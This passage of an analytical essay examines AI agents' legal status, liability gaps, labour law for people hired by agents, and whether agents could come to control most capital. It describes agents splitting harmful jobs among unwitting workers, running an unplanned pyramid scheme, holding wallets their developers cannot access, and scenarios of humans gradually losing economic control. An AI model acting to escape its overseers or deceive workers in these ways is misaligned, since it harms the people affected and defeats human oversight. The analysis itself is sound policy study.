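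A more immediate objection, which Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made in 2017, is that people would use an AI's legal personality to avoid their own debts. The phone-case shop's owner could put $100 in the agent's name, let it order $5,000 of stock on credit, take the profits in good months and leave the suppliers with $100 in a bad one. People can misuse companies in the same way, and the law has partial remedies, such as making owners pay when they abuse the company form. An agent with legal personality would need similar rules, probably including a minimum amount of capital or insurance.

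Punishment is also difficult. Krook points out that if a court banned one copy of an agent, a user could start another. Banning the whole model would also punish every other user's copy. A more modest proposal from Yonathan Arbel, Salib and Goldstein would group all of a person's agents into an "A-corp". The A-corp could make contracts and spend money, and a court could fine or bankrupt it. According to Krook, the proposal ties the agents to an identified human. This makes it much more practical than full legal personality, but it wouldn't create a business without an owner.

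### State laws against AI personality

At least three American states have rejected legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024. The lists of what is excluded suggest that legislators were as concerned about personhood for rivers and lakes as for software.

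These laws stop an agent from becoming a legal person, but they don't clearly stop it from running a company, which is already one. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, was written to close that gap. It would bar AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's director or manager, and would make owners or users responsible for harm the systems cause. Such a rule would block the companies Bayern and LoPucki describe much more effectively than a ban on personhood. Depending on how courts defined a manager, it could also apply to ordinary businesses that let an agent make most of their decisions.

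### When no worker knows the whole job

An agent can divide a harmful job into tasks that each look harmless. JURIST's commentary gives the example of someone who wants to learn another person's daily movements and has an agent hire a different stranger for each observation. No worker sees enough to understand the purpose. Checking listings one at a time, as RentAHuman might, wouldn't reveal the purpose either.

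Criminal law has long held that someone who plans a crime and has an unknowing person carry it out has committed the crime. The law calls the unknowing person an innocent agent. In an old English case that Krook recounts, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife, who knew nothing about the poison. In the same way, a user who tells an AI agent to organise a crime is guilty, while workers who unknowingly carry it out are not.

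The gap appears when no person planned the crime. Suppose a user asks an agent to make money, and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme by hiring people to register a company and arrange meetings. The user didn't intend a crime, the developer didn't foresee this one, and the workers may not have understood what they were part of. The agent planned the scheme, but it can't be guilty of a crime because it isn't a legal person.

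If the user is hidden, the workers may be the only people the police can identify, and Krook expects the authorities would have a strong incentive to hold them responsible. A worker who suspected the truth and chose not to ask could be liable, so innocent workers might have to explain why they didn't suspect anything.

Krook works through five scenarios with four parties each and finds that one of the 20 parties is clearly liable, ten might be liable depending on what they knew or how careful they were, and nine would not be. This overstates the liability gap, because five of the nine are the AI agent. Four of the 15 people and companies would not be liable. The count also doesn't show how often nobody in a scenario would be liable, which matters most to a victim.

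The gap is narrower in civil law, where a victim can win compensation by proving carelessness. As the risks of agents become better known, users will find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Krook compares an agent to a dangerous animal, whose keeper can be liable under English law for its attacks even without being careless. He proposes similar strict liability for users where a risk is common knowledge, and for developers whose systems endanger society as a whole. He would also make it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards.

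Krook would also hold the workers strictly liable for well-known risks, which seems much harder to defend. Someone paid $25 to take a photograph can refuse an obviously suspicious request but can't investigate the rest of the plan. The user can read the agent's records, and the marketplace can see every errand an account has posted. Requiring the user and the marketplace to check would do far more to prevent harm, though a careful criminal could still spread the errands over several accounts and marketplaces.

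## Labour law for people who take tasks from software

The worker who photographs the damaged phone cases has a contract with the shop's owner, because the law treats the agent's order as the owner's. Whether the owner owes anything beyond the $25 depends on whether the worker is an employee or a contractor. Employees generally have a right to a minimum wage, compensation for injuries at work and, in many countries, protection against unfair dismissal. Contractors get the terms they agreed to and bear most of the costs and risks.

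### How courts tell employees from contractors

Courts look mainly at how people work, whatever the contract calls them. They ask who sets the price and the hours, who supplies the equipment, whether the worker can turn jobs down, and how long the arrangement lasts. Control over how the work is done usually matters most. A homeowner can tell a plumber which tap to replace without becoming an employer, because the plumber decides how to do the job.

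In *Uber BV v Aslam* (2021), the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber's drivers were "workers", a British category between employee and contractor that carries a right to the minimum wage. According to JURIST, the main reason was how tightly Uber controlled their routes, fares and access to the app. The drivers have no supervisor in the car, but Uber sets the rewards and penalties in its software, so a rule in the app is as much the company's rule as one in a staff handbook.

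A company can also be liable when its software treats workers unlawfully, even if no manager singled anyone out. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against the food-delivery company Deliveroo, whose system gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes the case.

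These tests weigh many facts, so courts can classify similar workers differently. An Amsterdam appeals court decided in January 2026 that a group of Uber drivers were not employees. France's highest court reversed its earlier position in July 2025, after Uber changed its app.

An AI agent can go further than Uber's app and make rules that nobody at the company wrote, as Luna did with its attendance policy at Andon Market. But the company can still change the rule or replace the agent, so a court would have little reason to attribute the rule to anyone else. The tribunal in Air Canada's case reasoned similarly about the chatbot's promise.

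Algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay or dismiss workers, is already common in ordinary jobs. MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) describes an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six of its mostly rich member countries. The survey found such tools in 90 percent of American firms, 79 percent of European ones and 40 percent of Japanese ones. The definition is broad enough to include simple scheduling software, so these figures don't show how many people have software for a boss. Many of the managers worried that it was unclear who was accountable for a tool's decisions, or that they couldn't follow its logic.

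Workers can lose income when software deactivates their accounts by mistake. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once. Nearly half of those, or about one in seven of everyone surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing. People with a grievance may have been more likely to take part, which would inflate these figures.

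### One errand and one job

The warehouse visit and the clerk's job at Andon Market differ on almost every point that courts consider:

| | Warehouse errand | Job at Andon Market |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Worker chooses, before a deadline | Luna schedules shifts |
| Refusing work | Worker simply doesn't apply | Could cost the clerk the job |
| Duration | An hour or two | Open-ended |
| Supervision | Agent checks the photos afterwards | Luna sends messages and can use the cameras |
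| Pay | $25 if the agent accepts the photos | Guaranteed wages |

The clerk is clearly an employee. According to *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Andon Labs, the formal employer, has promised the staff fair wages and full legal protection. It would probably be their employer even without the paperwork, because it leases the shop, pays the wages and put Luna in charge. If Luna scheduled an illegally long shift, Andon Labs would be liable.

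The person running the errand is probably a contractor under most tests. JURIST's commentary argues that the more exactly an algorithm specifies a task, the stronger the case for employment. That seems too strong for a single errand, because exact instructions about the photos still leave the worker free to choose when to go, how to get there and whether to take the job. The case for employment would be much stronger if the agent booked the same person every morning, tracked each step of the visit and stopped offering work after one refusal. After three months, the arrangement would resemble a warehouse job, even if each visit had a separate $25 contract.

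California is harder on the owner. Under its ABC test, a worker is an employee unless the hiring business proves all of the following:

- A: The business doesn't control how the person works.
- B: The work is outside the usual course of the business.
- C: The worker has an independent trade of the same kind.

The phone-case shop could probably prove A. B is doubtful because checking stock is a normal part of selling goods, and C would fail if the worker were a student who had never inspected anything for anyone else. The owner could therefore be the worker's employer that afternoon without knowing it. California's minimum wage in 2026 is $16.90 an hour, so the $25 fee covers an hour at the warehouse. An ordinary commute doesn't count as work, but if an hour of this travel did, the owner would owe $33.80, and few people would sue over the missing $8.80.

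California exempts some referral agencies, including those that refer people for errands, from the ABC test if they meet a list of conditions. The exemption might protect the marketplace, but it doesn't cover the shop.

### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, known as the Platform Work Directive, makes it easier for people who work through platforms to prove that they are employees. It covers work done in the EU, even if the platform is based elsewhere. If the facts suggest that the platform directs and controls a worker, the law presumes employment, and the platform has to prove otherwise. National law determines which facts are enough. A courier might show that the app set the fee, tracked the route and offered fewer jobs after a refusal.

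The presumption doesn't reclassify anyone automatically, and it doesn't apply to tax, criminal or social security cases unless a country extends it to them. So a courier could win the minimum wage in court and still count as self-employed for social insurance.

The limits on monitoring protect contractors as well as employees, and they begin with recruitment. A platform's automated systems may not:

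- process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations
- collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work
- predict whether someone will join a union or strike
- infer traits such as ethnic origin, health, religion or migration status
- identify a worker by searching a database of faces or other biometric data

A platform may still compare a selfie with the same worker's earlier photo, where data-protection law allows it. It could record the worker's location at the warehouse but not on an evening out. The worker's consent doesn't make forbidden processing lawful, because someone who needs the income can't freely refuse.

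Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account or end the contract. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and must answer a request for review within two weeks. Software may decide to refuse payment, but the platform must give written reasons if an automated system made or helped make that decision. The people who oversee these systems must have the training and authority to overrule them. How much these rules help will depend on enforcement, since one person could approve 500 suspensions an hour by spending about seven seconds on each.

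The directive's rule on dismissal covers platforms but not ordinary employers. It would give a courier in Stockholm the right to a human decision, but not a barista in the café that Mona runs, because the café sells coffee and isn't a labour platform. The barista has to rely on Swedish employment law and the EU's general limits on automated decisions. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg that the café had passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities.

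### Whether it covers a marketplace like RentAHuman

Under the directive, a digital labour platform must organise paid work as an essential part of its service and use automated systems to monitor workers or to make or support decisions about them. According to the preamble, organising work means playing at least a significant role in matching workers with tasks, so a website that only advertises requests or displays the people available in an area is not covered.

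RentAHuman does more than that, since it holds the worker's pay in escrow and takes a share. Under the preamble, organising work can include payment processing, but it must at least include matching. The site probably qualifies if it ranks applicants or recommends workers. If it shows everyone the same list and leaves the choice to the requester's agent, its lawyers could reasonably argue that it is a noticeboard with a payment service.

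Even if RentAHuman qualifies, the presumption of employment may not help the worker much. It concerns the relationship between the worker and the platform, but on RentAHuman the shop's agent writes the instructions, chooses the worker and judges the photos. The marketplace could argue that it controlled none of this. The shop sells phone cases, so it isn't a labour platform. The directive was written for companies like Uber, which run the app, set the terms and manage the workers, and it fits badly when a customer's software does the managing.

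An agent-run business that sold warehouse inspections to other companies and sent people to do them would count as a platform, because organising work would be the service itself. The company behind the agent would have all of a platform's duties.

### Four countries on time

EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to an EUobserver count summarized in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans.

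Germany was one of eight countries without a published draft on December 1, by Simet and Bacciarelli's count. In September its labour ministry was still considering whether to require platforms to employ people directly rather than through subcontractors, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). The Czech government has a draft, with the main provisions planned for January 2027. It would require platforms that employ workers in the country to register with the labour inspectorate, wherever the platforms are incorporated (Szabová, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, 2026).

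The delay matters because a worker generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. In the countries that are late adopting the directive, workers can ask courts to read existing law in line with it, or sue the government for losses the delay has caused. The EU's top court can also fine governments, as it did in 2025 when it ordered Germany to pay €34 million for being late with the whistle-blower protection directive.

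### The ILO's convention

The ILO adopted its first treaty on platform work, Convention No. 193, on June 12, 2026, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. The United States and New Zealand voted against it and the United Kingdom abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Negotiators ran out of time to finish a companion recommendation with more detailed guidance. The convention binds only countries that ratify it.

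The ILO convention covers more people than the EU's presumption of employment because most of the convention's protections extend to the self-employed. Governments must take steps to prevent injuries to all platform workers, and workers must be able to leave, without punishment, a situation they reasonably believe is dangerous. The convention's definition of a platform includes any that "organizes and/or facilitates" work using automated decision-making. RentAHuman would find it harder to escape that wording than the EU's. However, the negotiating record supports excluding mere noticeboards, according to De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*.

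The convention is weaker on dismissal by software. Workers can ask for written reasons and, "as appropriate", a review, with "appropriate human involvement". De Stefano reads this as requiring a person who can examine the facts and reverse the decision, but governments that want to do less will probably read it differently. De Stefano, who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, acknowledges that the text is a compromise. Asian Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour* is more critical, arguing that labour groups had to give up some of their demands to suit companies' business models.

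### The EU AI Act and American rules

The EU's AI Act covers ordinary employers too. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they recruit or select people, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or monitor performance. These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Employers will then have to tell workers before using such a system and assign competent people to oversee it. The Act doesn't require a person to make the final decision, so Mona could still dismiss a barista as long as a person was able to intervene.

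The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes access to self-employment, so it could cover an agent that picks someone to run an errand. If the agent's developer never meant it for hiring, a shop owner who used it that way might take on the developer's heavier duties, such as testing and documenting the system, which few small shops could carry out.

The United States has no comparable federal law. Federal wage law covers workers who depend economically on the business that hires them, but not those who are in business for themselves. The Department of Labor's guidance on this distinction has changed from one administration to another. Most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't illegal. Andon Labs had people review Luna's recommendation to fire an employee, but no general rule in California required this review.

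California's legislature passed Senate Bill 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", in 2025. It would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone, and required them to tell workers about the systems they used. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that its notice requirements were unfocused and would burden businesses that used even innocuous tools.

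California does have narrower rules. Since October 2025, its civil rights regulations have made clear that bans on job discrimination apply to automated decisions, and employers must keep the relevant records for four years. From January 2027, businesses that use software to replace human judgement in hiring, pay, work allocation or dismissal will have to notify the people affected, including contractors, and, with exceptions, let them opt out. These privacy rules apply only to businesses with large revenues or a lot of personal data, so the phone-case shop would be exempt.

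Proposition 22, which California's voters approved in 2020, sets separate rules for drivers and couriers who work through apps. They can be contractors, but the companies must provide accident insurance and pay at least 120 percent of the minimum wage for time spent on a job. Waiting time doesn't count. If the local minimum is $16.90, a courier who is busy for 40 minutes of an hour is guaranteed $13.52 for that hour.

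### What an errand worker still lacks

The EU's AI Act gives some help to workers who can't tell whether they are dealing with a person or an agent. Since August 2026, developers have had to design systems that deal directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. The rule covers an agent that messages an applicant, but it is less clear whether it covers a listing that software posts and a person then takes over. Knowing that the requester is software also doesn't give the worker anyone to sue if the $25 never arrives, so a name and address would be more useful.

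Minimum-wage laws are hard to apply to very short tasks, even for employees, because unpaid time spent looking for work and travelling can exceed the time spent on the job. Contractors usually have no minimum wage. About 1,000 delivery workers surveyed in Paris and Bordeaux, where most platforms treat them as self-employed, earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. The ILO's convention only asks governments to consider a minimum for self-employed workers like them.

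If the worker slips in the warehouse and breaks a wrist, the injury could cost far more than the errand pays. In California, an employee could claim on the employer's insurance without proving that anyone was careless, but a contractor would have to prove that the warehouse or the shop was at fault. The agent may have had no information about the slippery floor or the forklifts crossing it. The directive's specific duties on safety wouldn't help a contractor either, because they protect only employees.

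Tax authorities may never learn about income from these tasks. A worker who did 120 errands in a year at $25 each would earn $3,000. American payment networks have to report someone's receipts to the federal government only above $20,000 and 200 transactions, though some states set lower thresholds. The worker would still owe tax, and might get an unexpected bill years later. Platforms in the EU already have to report what people earn from personal services, so the gap in American reporting is mostly a policy choice.

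Cross-border workers are the hardest to protect. If the shop's agent hires a designer in Dhaka for $80 and doesn't pay, the EU's directive doesn't apply, and suing in California would cost far more than that. Under the ILO's convention, the law of the country where the work takes place should "preferably" apply, and workers must have easy access to a remedy. But the United States voted against the convention and Bangladesh abstained, so neither seems likely to ratify it soon.

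Discrimination by an automated recruiter is difficult to prove from a single hiring decision. Amazon once trained an experimental recruiting tool on ten years of its own hiring data, and the tool learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's". Amazon could find the pattern because it had many résumés to compare. A shop that hires one person a month makes too few decisions to reveal a pattern, though one might appear across thousands of shops using the same model. The main US federal law against job discrimination also doesn't protect independent contractors, who must rely on narrower laws such as a ban on racial discrimination in contracts.

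One way round the first problem is to sue the company whose software does the screening. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant to bring discrimination claims against Workday, which supplies such software to many employers, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. A similar claim against the developer of a general-purpose model would be harder, because the developer may not know that anyone is using the model to hire.

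### Whether new duties would help

Those who think existing law is enough can point out that courts have already dealt with management by software without a new statute, as in *Uber BV v Aslam*. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems, although the Netherlands hadn't yet adopted the directive.

But such cases take years and need a defendant worth suing. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that riders for the delivery company Glovo were employees, and the authorities are still seeking about €450 million from it. Simet and Bacciarelli argue that workers shouldn't have to secure their rights "one lawsuit at a time", and their argument is even stronger for people who earn $25 from a stranger.

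The other objection is that new duties would end work that both sides want. In the earlier example, the agent could expect to gain $11 from the warehouse visit. If compliance added $5 in costs, the agent would still gain $6 and hire someone. If it added $12, the agent would lose money and not hire anyone. Cheaper tasks, which are common on RentAHuman, are more vulnerable to added costs.

The cost depends heavily on the duty. Verifying the identity of a person responsible for each account might cost $10, or ten cents an errand if the account posts 100. The marketplace could keep the name private unless there is a dispute, so requesters with good reasons for anonymity would lose little. A label showing that an agent posted the task costs almost nothing, but someone has to check it, because outsiders can't verify RentAHuman's own labels.

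Platform liability costs more because the cost grows with the number of tasks. If one visit in 10,000 led to a $20,000 injury, insurance would cost at least $2 a visit. That seems reasonable for a warehouse visit but excessive for an online survey, so the duty should depend on the risk. Making the marketplace liable for unpaid fees would cost even less if it already held the money in escrow.

The case for treating every errand as employment is the weakest. Payroll, tax deductions and dismissal procedures could easily cost more than $25, and most of them do little for someone who works for an hour and never returns. Proposition 22 shows that a state can require accident insurance and a minimum rate without making people employees. Its critics reasonably object that it gave drivers less than they would have had under the ABC test. Similar rules would still be an improvement for someone photographing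 phone cases in a warehouse, who in practice now has neither the insurance nor the minimum rate.

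## Whether agents could come to control most online capital

The full claim also requires agents to come to direct more capital than people do. This could happen if owners let agents make decisions about their existing money, or if the funds and firms that agents run earn more than the rest. In both cases people would still have the residual claim, which supports only the middle reading. A third route, and the only one that would support the strong reading, is for assets to end up with software that nobody directs, for example if the phone-case shop's owner died and the agent went on trading from a wallet only it could open.

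### Delegation and older automation

Software already places most of the orders in two large markets. Industry estimates from recent years put programmatic buying, the automated purchase of advertising space, at about nine-tenths of American spending on digital display ads. That share includes deals at prices people agreed in advance. Estimates for algorithmic trading vary with the definition, but programs probably account for well over half of the shares traded in the United States. These predecessors of AI agents have not taken control of either market, so agents could place most orders online without controlling most of the capital.

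A reasonable test of whether software controls money is how differently it could spend that money without breaking its instructions. Suppose a shop owner tells an advertising system to pay up to 50 cents for a click from someone searching for phone cases, and to stop at $20 a day. The system may make thousands of bids, but the owner has chosen the product, the audience, the price and the budget. If the owner instead provides $600 a month and asks for as much profit as possible, the system chooses whom to reach and which products to promote. An index fund's software has almost no control by this test, because a published list determines what it buys.

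Software with little control can still do a lot of damage. American regulators found that on May 6, 2010, a fund company used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures at a pace tied to trading volume, whatever the price. A person had decided to sell, and the program controlled only the pace. Hadfield and Koh note that automated trading probably worsened that day's "Flash Crash", which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Prices mostly recovered within the hour.

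In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues judge that people have delegated only a small number of economic choices to algorithms for trading, logistics and product recommendation, though they have not measured this. They suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much AI spends without supervision, which would be much more informative than counting orders.

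AI agents can accept far broader instructions than older trading programs. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to use them first in markets where they already hire human agents, such as property and some kinds of investment. Someone whose financial adviser manages their savings has already handed over most of the decisions, so replacing the adviser with an AI agent is a small step. Shahidi and colleagues also expect people to use agents to find and test other agents, in which case people would delegate even the choice of manager.

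Firms might hand over final decisions simply because agents make fewer mistakes. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Zhong in which each decision-maker in a chain can correct errors or introduce new ones. Whoever has the highest ratio of corrections to new errors should decide last. Suppose a person reviewing advertising plans fixes 40 percent of the bad ones and spoils 10 percent of the good ones, a ratio of 4. An agent fixes 30 percent and spoils 5 percent, a ratio of 6, so it should decide last even though the person fixes more of the bad plans.

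The gain may be small, though. If half the plans start out good, 72.25 percent end up good when the agent decides last and 71.25 percent when the person does. A firm could therefore keep the person in charge and end up with only one fewer good plan in every hundred. It might not do so under pressure from competitors, especially if the agent kept improving.

### How fast agent-run capital could grow

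Agents could also gain a majority without further delegation, if the capital they already run grew faster than the rest. Let R be the ratio of agent-run to human-run capital. After t years,

R(t) = R(0) × e^((a − h) × t)

where a and h are the yearly growth rates of agent-run and human-run capital, with continuous compounding. If agents start with 1 percent of the total, R(0) is 1/99, and they reach half when R is 1. With a ten-point growth advantage, this takes about 46 years:

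| Agents' starting share | Ten-point advantage | Fifty-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 69 years | 14 years |
| 1% | 46 years | 9 years |
| 10% | 22 years | 4 years |

A fifty-point advantage for nine years would be extraordinary. Most agent-run businesses so far have lost money, so agents' capital may well be growing more slowly than the rest at present, in which case their share would shrink. Success also tends to reduce an advantage. A trading strategy that earns a high return on $1 million may earn a much lower return on $1 billion, because larger trades move prices and competitors copy the strategy.

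The best argument that agents' share of capital could grow rapidly is that new technology often creates new kinds of capital. Millidge (2025), in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, compares people who own capital today with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and could have invested in factories and railways. But much of the growth went to new firms, some of which used a small loan to build one factory and its profits to build the next. Investors today can buy an index of large public companies, but not a share in every new startup. If agents founded the fastest-growing firms, people invested in established firms could fall behind.

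The formula relies on the strong assumptions that both rates stay constant and that no money moves between the two pools. If the owners of agent-run businesses took out an extra 10 percent of the capital each year to spend, a ten-point advantage would disappear.

Transfers in the other direction have an even larger effect. If owners moved 2 percent of human-run capital to agents each year, agents' share would rise from 1 percent to half in about 34 years without any growth advantage, or in 14 years at 5 percent a year. Moving 2 percent a year would also cut the 46 years in the table to about 16. A large asset manager could also put an agent in charge of hundreds of billions of dollars in a single decision. So agents are unlikely to direct most online capital within a decade or two unless owners choose to give them control of it.

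### Truth Terminal and money that nobody directs

The best-known candidate for an AI with its own money is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the researcher Andy Ayrey made from an open model. It began posting on X in June 2024. In July, the investor Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address it had posted. That October, crypto traders created a joke token called GOAT in response to its posts, and the bot endorsed the token. According to CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, the tokens allocated to the bot became worth more than $1 million, and some people called the bot the first AI millionaire.

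Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* reports that Ayrey personally controlled the bot, modified its code and could have shut it down at any moment. He told CIP that he chose among the continuations the model wrote. In Protos' view, Andreessen was giving money to Ayrey, who had the legal duties that come with owning it.

Later arrangements still relied on people. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* describes a foundation meant to protect the bot from outside interference, with full autonomy as the eventual goal. When the wallet's managers wanted to sell some of another token, Ayrey and a finance committee discussed it and accepted an anonymous buyer's offer. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding* also mentions a stream of crypto promoters nudging the bot towards their own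 coins.

Most of the paper gains also went to people. *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) reported in late October 2024 that GOAT had recently reached a valuation of $300 million. A $1 million holding would be a third of 1 percent of that. The rest belonged to traders, who could profit by selling to later buyers. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent Millionaire* (Lazar, 2024) places the project somewhere between performance art, alignment research and a pump-and-dump scheme, in which promoters talk up an asset and then sell it.

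Truth Terminal's posts helped to create a market, and Ayrey says its humour persuaded him to act on its behalf. But influencing the people who hold the keys gives an agent much less power than controlling the money itself.

Developers can choose to give up access to an agent's accounts and wallet. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes an experiment in which an agent ran inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. The passwords for the agent's email and Twitter accounts were held there, and the developers never had them. A cryptocurrency wallet can work the same way if the software generates the wallet's secret key inside the environment and never lets it out. Anyone can check that the agent is running the published code.

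This settles who can spend the money, but the agent still depends on people. Someone has to pay for the server and can switch it off, and the developers' code still shapes what the agent does. If the server failed and there was no backup of the key, nobody, including the agent, could spend the money. An agent that paid its own hosting bills and kept copies elsewhere would be harder to stop, but Truth Terminal was far from doing this.

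Undirected assets could also accumulate without anyone planning it. Hadfield and Koh discuss a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either more machines or goods for people. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than one for one, and buyers can't reliably tell them from ordinary machines. In every stable outcome, machines end up producing only machines, and human consumption falls to zero.

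Under the growth formula, even a rare mutant matters. If one machine in a thousand is a mutant and its kind grows by 10 percent a year while the others only replace themselves, mutants are the majority after about 73 years. The model depends on buyers failing to detect the mutants. In practice, an owner whose machines used more and more electricity and delivered fewer phone cases would probably notice within months, but the danger is greater where the output is hard to judge.

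### How people could lose control

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose control of the economy even if no AI system tried to seize it. For the economy, the argument of Kulveit and colleagues runs roughly as follows:

1. The economy serves people largely because it depends on their work and spending.
2. AI becomes a cheaper substitute for human work, including decisions about investment, and firms that refuse to use it lose to firms that do.
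3. People then earn less and decide less, so strikes, boycotts and shopping choices have less effect.
4. Where markets already reward harmful behaviour, AI follows those incentives more effectively.
5. Governments and culture fail to correct this, because economic power shapes them and they too come to depend less on people.
6. People eventually can't direct resources in any meaningful way, and can't reverse the change.

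The starting point is well supported, since consumer spending is about 70 percent of US output and pay for labour has been about 60 percent for over a century. But if wages disappeared, businesses could still serve customers who live on dividends or government payments. They would lose a reason to serve people with neither source of income.

The outcome depends largely on whether competition forces firms to hand decisions to agents. Agents' poor record at choosing products suggests that competition may instead favour firms under human direction, particularly where customers' tastes are hard to predict. Shared mistakes are another reason for caution. Suppose 100 funds each have a 5 percent chance of a ruinous error in a year. If the errors are independent, about five funds fail each year. If all 100 use the same model and make the same error, none fails in most years, but all fail together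 about once in twenty years. Investors and insurers might reasonably pay extra to avoid that.

This advantage could still disappear as agents improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while agents still needed people for difficult decisions, firms would have a lasting reason to keep those people. Given how quickly agents have improved in the past year, it would be unwise to count on a stop in progress.

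Owners can also withdraw their money, so an agent that loses money or ignores its instructions may soon have nothing to manage. Withdrawal is a weaker check on an agent that earns good returns while taking over more of the decisions. If an agent earns 12 percent a year and a human manager earns 8 percent, $100,000 grows in twenty years to about $965,000 with the agent and $466,000 with the human. Few people would give up half their savings to preserve human control of the economy, especially when one person's withdrawal makes no difference to the outcome.

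There is already some evidence that software responds effectively to bad incentives. Hadfield and Koh cite laboratory studies and a study of German petrol stations in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. They also warn that agents' mistakes could distort prices. Random errors in judging owners' tastes mostly cancel out across a million shopping agents, but if all the agents lean slightly towards the same marketplace, its sellers can charge more even when the owners don't particularly want their goods.

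The law is another safeguard, because it assigns ownership to people and companies, and a court can order the return of their assets. To hold most capital lawfully, agents would need a change in the law or something like a company without members, which is untested. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that governments make the law, and that their reasons for looking after people could weaken. A government that depends on citizens' taxes needs those citizens to be productive, but if it came to depend on taxes from AI companies instead, it might come to resemble an oil state, which can ignore its population.

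That comparison is plausible, but it makes the argument much more speculative, since it requires economic, political and cultural safeguards to fail together. Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but direct a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't afford land, energy or food. The middle reading requires only relative disempowerment. Because this could happen while most owners were pleased with their returns, it is easier to believe and would be harder to organise against.

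### Who would collect the profits

If people keep the residual claim, the obvious candidates to hold it are the companies that develop the models, the platforms where agents trade, and whoever already owns capital.

A few developers could make large profits if their agents were much better than everyone else's. Hadfield and Koh describe a feedback loop in which agents' work produces data that improves the agents, which favours firms that already run many of them. A developer could also charge competing shops for agents that are good at keeping prices high. But competition and freely downloadable models limit what developers can charge. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, note that most profits from a new technology have usually gone to the owners of things that complement it. Railways, for example, mainly enriched people whose goods they could carry.

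Access to customers is one such complement, and platforms own it. Suppose 1,000 shops use equally good agents, and each shop would earn $10 from an extra sale before advertising. The agents all bid for the same customers, so the advertising cost per sale rises towards $10, and most of the gain goes to the platform selling the ads. A shop would keep more only if it had something the others lacked, such as a popular design.

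Existing owners of capital have a claim on all of these businesses through their shares. Trammell and Patel argue that these owners would eventually own nearly everything. They begin from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because extra tools are of little use without more workers to use them. When owners accumulated more capital, its returns fell and wages rose, which limited inequality.

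Whether the correction continues depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms replace labour with capital when relative prices change. Suppose capital per worker rises 10 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the return on capital falls about 20 percent relative to wages, so capital's income falls relative to labour's. With an elasticity of 2, the relative return falls only about 5 percent, so capital's income rises relative to labour's. Albrecht points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates are well below one. Trammell and Patel agree about the past, but expect the elasticity to rise above one when robots and AI can do every kind of work. Past estimates can't show whether this will happen, because they come from economies where machines still needed people.

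After full automation, almost all income would go to owners, and ownership is already very unequal. Trammell and Patel report that the richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of the public stocks that households hold, while the poorer half own 1 percent. If AI agents brought these shareholders an extra $1 trillion a year in profit, each person in the richest 1 percent would get about $159,000 and each person in the poorer half about $59.

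Private firms could widen the gap further, since small investors usually can't buy into them. These firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Trammell and Patel also expect fewer new fortunes once machines replace entrepreneurs. Founders who weren't rich before now get some of the wealth their companies create, but all the wealth from a company started by an agent would go to whoever supplied the money.

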